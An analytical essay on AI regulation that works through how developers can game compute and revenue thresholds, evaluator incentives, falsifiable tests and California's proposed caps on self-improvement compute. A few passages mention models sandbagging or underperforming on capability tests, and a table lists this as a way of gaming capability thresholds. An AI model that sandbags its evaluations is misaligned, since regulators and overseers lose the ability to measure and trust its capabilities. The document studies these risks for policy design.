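The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), published in June, proposes combining compute and financial thresholds. The duties would apply to developers of models that require more than 10^25 FLOP if the developer also earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A company above all three thresholds could escape the duties by reducing its compute, or by lowering both its AI revenue and its research spending. The spending test closes a gap in California's law, under which a well-funded laboratory with no product avoids the heavier duties however large its models are.

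### Adding up runs, companies and years

A developer that can divide an activity into pieces can keep each piece below the threshold. California's law prevents two of the simplest divisions by adding the compute used for later fine-tuning to that of the original training run, and by combining the revenue of affiliated companies. It does not combine the compute of separate models, so a company that trains three specialist models at 0.6 × 10^26 FLOP each, instead of one general model at 1.8 × 10^26, has no frontier model under the law.

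Counting each developer's total training compute over a year would cover a company that split a large run into smaller ones. It would also cover a company that trained 20 small models at 0.06 × 10^26 operations each, even if none of them was dangerous. Lawmakers could instead add up only runs that share data, code or an earlier model, but they would then have to define a related run, which is hard to do, as distillation has shown.

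Averaging revenue over several years makes it less useful to move income from one year to the next. A company with revenue of $505 million can get below California's revenue threshold by postponing a little over $5 million of sales. If the law used a three-year average, a company with an average of $505 million would have to postpone more than $15 million, and those sales would then count in the next three averages. But an average reacts slowly in an industry that grows this fast. A developer with revenue of $100 million, $300 million and $900 million in successive years has an average of $433 million, so it would be exempt even after its revenue reached $900 million. Using the highest of the three years avoids that problem, and a company gains nothing by dipping below the threshold for one year. The drawback is that companies that really have shrunk would keep their old duties for up to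 two more years.

### Designation and rebuttal

The European AI Act lets the Commission designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, and lets a provider above that threshold argue that its model poses no such risk. Both provisions reduce the gain from keeping training compute just below the threshold.

If a developer that stops at the threshold still has a 40 per cent chance of designation, the $5 million saving is worth only $3 million on average. The range of plans for which stopping is worthwhile then shrinks from 25 to 19 per cent above the threshold. Allowing rebuttal reduces the expected cost of crossing the threshold. If a developer can spend $500,000 on a case with an even chance of success, that cost falls from $5 million to $3 million, and the range shrinks by the same amount. Neither change is large, because the range depends on the square root of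 the saving. Designation would be a much stronger deterrent if it cost more than complying from the start, for instance because the provider had to test a finished model in a hurry. If late compliance cost $10 million, an even chance of designation would remove the gain from stopping.

Officials can designate only models they know about, so to use this power they need a source of information about models below the threshold. The power also gives them discretion, and companies will lobby over how officials use it. California's legislature rejected a weaker form. According to the California State Assembly, lawmakers removed a provision of SB 53 that would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it covers. They replaced it with a yearly report in which the Department of Technology can only recommend changes.

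### Having someone else measure

When New York moved exam marking away from the students' own schools, the tampering appeared to end. The markers no longer had a motive or an opportunity to tamper. An outside evaluator of AI models may still have some motive, because the developer often chooses and pays the evaluator.

Anthropic pitched a draft federal bill to Congress in the autumn of 2026. It would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That condition rules out a bonus for a good result, but an evaluator who hopes to be hired again still has a reason to avoid a severe report. If a developer pays an evaluator $1 million a year, and a severe report would lower the chance of renewal from 90 to 60 per cent, writing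 that report costs the evaluator $300,000 on average.

Anthropic had itself warned in June of "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the least demanding evaluator. Its framework suggested that government agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers, and that a common industry fund could pay them. Under random assignment, a lenient report no longer helps an evaluator win its next contract. However, the assigned evaluator may know nothing about the developer's systems, and Anthropic accepts that a mature supply of independent evaluators does not yet exist.

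Much would depend on these evaluators under the October draft. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Because this harm would not yet have happened, the running variable would be a forecast. Anthropic said it would revise the draft after safety advocates objected that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

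Congress could choose other approaches to oversight. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent organisations. The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

An outside auditor also needs a measurement method. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised OpenAI's proposals for federal law for giving much more detail on overriding state laws than on how to measure models, where to set thresholds and who should do the assessing. If the law does not specify whether discarded runs count towards training compute, even an honest auditor has to decide.

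Under the Spanish and Illinois rules, staying below the threshold also avoids inspection. Lawmakers could set a lower threshold for inspection by requiring a one-page compute total from every developer with a run above, say, 0.3 × 10^26 FLOP, and auditing one in five of these totals at random. A developer planning a run of 1.02 × 10^26 could still train a slightly smaller model to stay under the main threshold, but it might be audited anyway.

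### Hidden and random thresholds

A developer can't aim just below a threshold without knowing where it is. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) explores a related idea with a theoretical model in which an agent works on two tasks for a principal, and only the agent knows which task is easier. If the rewards are known in advance, the agent concentrates on the easier task. Under an opaque scheme, the agent doesn't know which task will bring the higher reward.

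Suppose a developer has 10 units of effort to divide between making a model more honest and making it harder to misuse. If the payment scheme is known in advance and pays $0.5 million per unit on either task, the developer can put all 10 units into the easier task and be certain of earning $5 million. If the scheme instead pays $1 million per unit for only one task, chosen by coin toss after the work is done, putting everything into one task earns either $10 million or nothing, while splitting the effort equally earns $5 million whichever task is chosen. Both strategies earn $5 million on average, so a developer that dislikes risk will split its effort.

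Ederer and colleagues found that opacity reduces gaming in this way but exposes the agent to more risk, which the principal normally has to compensate for. They also identified environments in which opaque schemes beat transparent ones and eliminate all the losses caused by the agent's private knowledge. The argument depends on the agent being risk-averse. A company to which $5 million is trivial has little reason to hedge and would keep choosing the cheaper task.

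Their model is about rewards for effort and contains no legal threshold, but the earlier compute example can illustrate the effect of a random threshold. Suppose officials draw the threshold from between 0.8 and 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP after each run. The chance of having to comply, and so the expected cost, would then rise evenly across that range instead of jumping at one point, even though the duties are not divided. A developer that wanted a run of 1.02 × 10^26 would do best to trim it by about 6 per cent, which lowers its chance of facing the duties from 55 to 40 per cent. Developers with other plans would stop at other figures, so most of the pile would vanish, although the total amount of trimming would be the same as before.

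The lack of legal certainty is a serious objection to random or secret thresholds. A company ought to be able to find out what the law requires before it acts, especially when it faces penalties. Under a random threshold, two developers with identical runs could have different duties. A fixed, secret threshold would treat them alike, but the first few enforcement cases would reveal roughly where it was, and anyone who learned it early would have an advantage over competitors.

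Secrecy is easier to defend for the checks than for the threshold itself. A limit on the dishonesty rate, such as 0.5, can be public while the test questions stay private, as 500 of the MASK test's questions do. An auditor can likewise check compliance with a public threshold of 10^26 FLOP without announcing whose records it will open this year.

### Tests that people can falsify

Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, asked which test is best when the person taking it can cheat. In their model, a receiver wants to approve only cases that meet a baseline standard, and an agent who wants approval can secretly falsify the test's inputs at a cost. They proved that the best tests for the receiver set a stricter standard than the baseline and sometimes approve cases that fall short of it.

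Suppose a model is acceptable if its true safety score is at least 80, approval is worth $1 million to its developer, and inflating the score costs $100,000 a point. With a pass mark of 80, developers of models with true scores between 70 and 80 will inflate them and pass. If the tester raises the pass mark to 90, the developer of a model at 79 would need 11 extra points, which cost more than approval is worth. The developer of a model at 80 needs 10 points and just breaks even. Acceptable models between 80 and 90 now pass only if their developers inflate the scores, and unacceptable models fail. In the paper's analysis, this inflation is productive because it separates acceptable models from the rest, but it is also wasteful. In an earlier version of the paper, Skreta and Perez called the best test under secret falsification inefficient because it may involve falsification at a large cost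 to the agent, who is the developer in this example.

Approving a few weaker cases reduces the waste. If a model that would score 79 without manipulation has a 20 per cent chance of approval, its developer gains only $800,000 by making approval certain, and would pay for at most eight extra points. The tester can then lower the pass mark from 90 to 88, and give scores below 79 smaller chances of approval so that nobody gains by inflating a score from 75 to 79.

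The stricter standard resembles a guard band, but a guard band allows for honest error, so its width depends on how noisy the test is, whereas the margin in this model depends on how easily someone can cheat and how much approval is worth. If a developer can easily train an AI model on the test's answers, the margin would need to be very wide, and it would be better to make cheating harder, for instance by writing new questions.

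Perez-Richet and Skreta also found that being able to detect falsification improves the best test, provided the test can give results other than pass and fail. A suspicious result can then lose some of its value without leading to outright rejection.

No regulator is likely to adopt the lottery for weaker cases. Officials would have to approve some models they believe to be unsafe and treat identical models differently. For a risk such as help with biological weapons, even a small chance of approval may be unacceptable. The stricter standard is easier to use, but honest developers with acceptable models would fail unless they exaggerated, which the law might also punish.

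### What California has to weigh

The California Department of Technology must consider several of these points in its review of the state's definitions, due by 1 January 2027. It must take account of thresholds in federal law and international standards, and of comments from academics, companies and others. The law also lists three practical criteria. Developers should be able to determine as early as possible, ideally before training starts, whether a definition covers them. That determination should be simple, and people other than the developer should be able to verify it.

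Of the definitions in the table, only revenue does well on all three, provided that the developer publishes audited accounts.

| What the definition uses | Known before training? | Simple? | Can outsiders check it? | Gaming that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for one model | Mostly, from the plan | Only if the law says what counts | Poorly | Trimming or recounting |
| Developer's total revenue last year | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it publishes audited accounts | Moving sales between years |
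| Developer's research spending | Mostly | Only with a definition of research | Partly | Relabelling costs |
| Measured capability | No | No | Only with access to the model | Weak elicitation, sandbagging |
| Designation by a regulator | No | Yes, once the list exists | Yes | Lobbying, or hiding abilities |

The early-determination criterion is almost enough on its own to rule out hidden and random thresholds. It also counts against capability thresholds, even though capability is closest to what the law is about. Revenue does well on verifiability but is a weak indicator of how dangerous a model is. The department will have to decide how much accuracy to give up for a number that people can check.

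A separate California review proposed some duties that have no threshold. Its recommendations, which the Governor of California announced in November 2026, included baseline standards for all AI developers, set by the state rather than the companies, and independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Developers can't avoid a duty that applies to everyone by staying below a threshold. The drawback is that the smallest developers also have to comply, so such standards would need to be cheap to meet or apply only to particular activities.

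### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic's proposed compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP is a tenth of California's. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote in October that the draft bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", but that some of its ideas could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November he argued that compliance would burden small developers more than rich laboratories. *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (EconoTimes, 2026) put the leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

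The arithmetic behind this objection is sound, since duties that cost $5 million would take 10 per cent of a company's revenue at $50 million and 1 per cent at $500 million. But the objection applies fully only to a rule based on compute alone. Under Anthropic's June framework, a start-up with $50 million in AI revenue and $200 million in research spending would have no duties, however much compute it used. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta as the companies the framework would cover. Anthropic said the October draft represented the framework's proposals. If the final text includes the financial conditions, Sacks's stronger point is the word "eventually", because more AI companies will pass $500 million in revenue as the industry grows.

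A fixed compute threshold becomes a worse guide to ability over time, so it can miss dangerous models and include harmless ones. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* noted that the efficiency of training methods has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, a result that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need 1.25 × 10^25 in four years, and lowering the threshold tenfold would offset about four and a half years of progress. Cheaper computing also pushes more models over any fixed threshold, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warned.

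There is already some evidence of the first problem. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that California's threshold would not cover DeepSeek's then-latest models, although US government tests found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The risk of gaming depends on how many developers plan training runs near the threshold and have enough at stake to change them. A laboratory planning a run of 10^27 FLOP would have to cut its compute by 90 per cent to get below 10^26, and by 99 per cent to get below 10^25. The lower threshold is therefore harder for the largest developers to avoid, and the financial conditions exempt most of the smaller developers that might otherwise have cut their compute to stay below it. Together, these leave fewer companies with a reason to adjust their compute.

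Companies would have a reason to adjust their accounts instead. California uses a company's total revenue, whereas Anthropic's test uses only revenue from AI. Suppose a software company sells $3 billion of office subscriptions that include an AI assistant. If it attributes 17 per cent of the price to the assistant, its AI revenue is $510 million. At 16 per cent it is $480 million, and either share might be reasonable. Companies could make similar choices under the research test, for example by booking some researchers' salaries as product support. Chinese firms did the reverse, relabelling other costs as research to qualify for a tax break.

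There is still a good case for basing a threshold on the developer's size or spending. These change more slowly than the compute of one model, so a company can't escape the rules by using less compute in a single training run. The most important duties, such as security, incident reporting and honest risk assessment, also concern the company as a whole. However, a size test will always miss a small developer with a dangerous model.

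Under a threshold based on capability, a developer that cuts its training compute but keeps the same dangerous ability in its model stays above the line, and one that really removes the ability has done what the law intended. Anthropic suggested that such a threshold may make sense over time, as the compute needed for dangerous models falls. Capability thresholds are hard to apply because the tests are weak and models can perform below their ability when tested.

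Lawmakers could use compute to decide who must be tested, and the test results to decide who has the full duties. If testing cost $500,000, stopping short of the compute line would be worthwhile only for developers who had planned to exceed it by no more than about 7 per cent, compared with 25 per cent when the full duties, at $5 million, begin at the line. Someone would still have to watch for gaming of the tests, which would matter much more.

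### Caps on the share of compute

On 7 December 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta and Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, a California bill that would cap the share of a company's computing power used for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Companies would also have to wait before using new models internally to train others. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), leading developers would publish monthly figures for the compute they use for safety and for advancing capabilities, independent evaluators would verify those figures, and the state's emergency services office would adjust the cap and the waiting period every quarter.

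A company can meet a cap on the share of compute used for self-improvement by changing either the numerator or the denominator. Suppose a laboratory uses 30 of its 100 units of compute for self-improvement and the cap is 25 per cent. It could switch five units to other work, which is the bill's purpose. It could relabel five units as product development. Or it could rent 20 more units to serve customers, which would lower the share to 30 out of 120, or 25 per cent, without reducing the research. A company that doubled its total compute could nearly double its self-improvement work and stay under the cap. An absolute limit would prevent this, but it would not adjust for a company's size.

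The labels are a harder problem because some work doesn't belong entirely in one category. For example, an AI agent might write code that makes a model run faster, which gives customers quicker answers and also makes the next training run cost less. Or a safety team might build a system that grades answers for honesty, and engineers might later use it to reward a successor model during training. The safety team's work may not have been self-improvement when it started. The waiting period raises a similar question, because a company could call a new model an update of an old one.

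Lawmakers can put the burden of proof on the company by counting every research job towards the cap unless the company shows that it belongs elsewhere. That rule might discourage safety research whose results could be useful in training. Evaluators could check the labels by sampling. Suppose a company reports a share of 22 per cent, and a random sample of 200 of its other jobs, weighted by compute, finds 10 that should have counted. The estimated share is then 25.9 per cent, with a sampling error that puts it between about 23.5 and 28 per cent. Because that range includes 25 per cent, evaluators would need a larger sample or a guard band to decide whether the company broke a cap set at that level.

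The rule that decides which companies a law covers is also a threshold. Becker said that the bill would apply to the five laboratories moving fastest, without naming them. A company that doesn't know how fast its rivals are moving can't easily aim to rank sixth and avoid the law, just as executives can't aim slightly above a bonus goal that depends on their competitors' results. The company also can't be sure whether the law will apply to it next quarter.

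Other proposals are stricter or less specific. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) described a package that would impose a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. A moratorium is in effect a cap of zero, so every doubtful classification would matter. Hashim and colleagues reported that the SAFE AI Act in Congress would let a federal agency require companies to keep within limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development.

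Under rules like these, lawmakers want laboratories to stay below the limit. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) reported the California limits as "speed limits", and a driver who stays just below a speed limit is obeying it. If all five laboratories reported shares of 24 per cent under a cap of 25, and had actually moved their chips to other work, the bunching would show that the cap was working. An investigator would need to examine how the laboratories labelled their jobs, not how close they came to the cap.

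The 10^26 threshold is different because it adds duties for developers of larger models rather than forbidding those models. A developer that trains a smaller, less capable model has reduced the risk that the duties were meant to manage, so lawmakers have little reason to object. The threshold needs changing only if developers recover the lost capability by other means.
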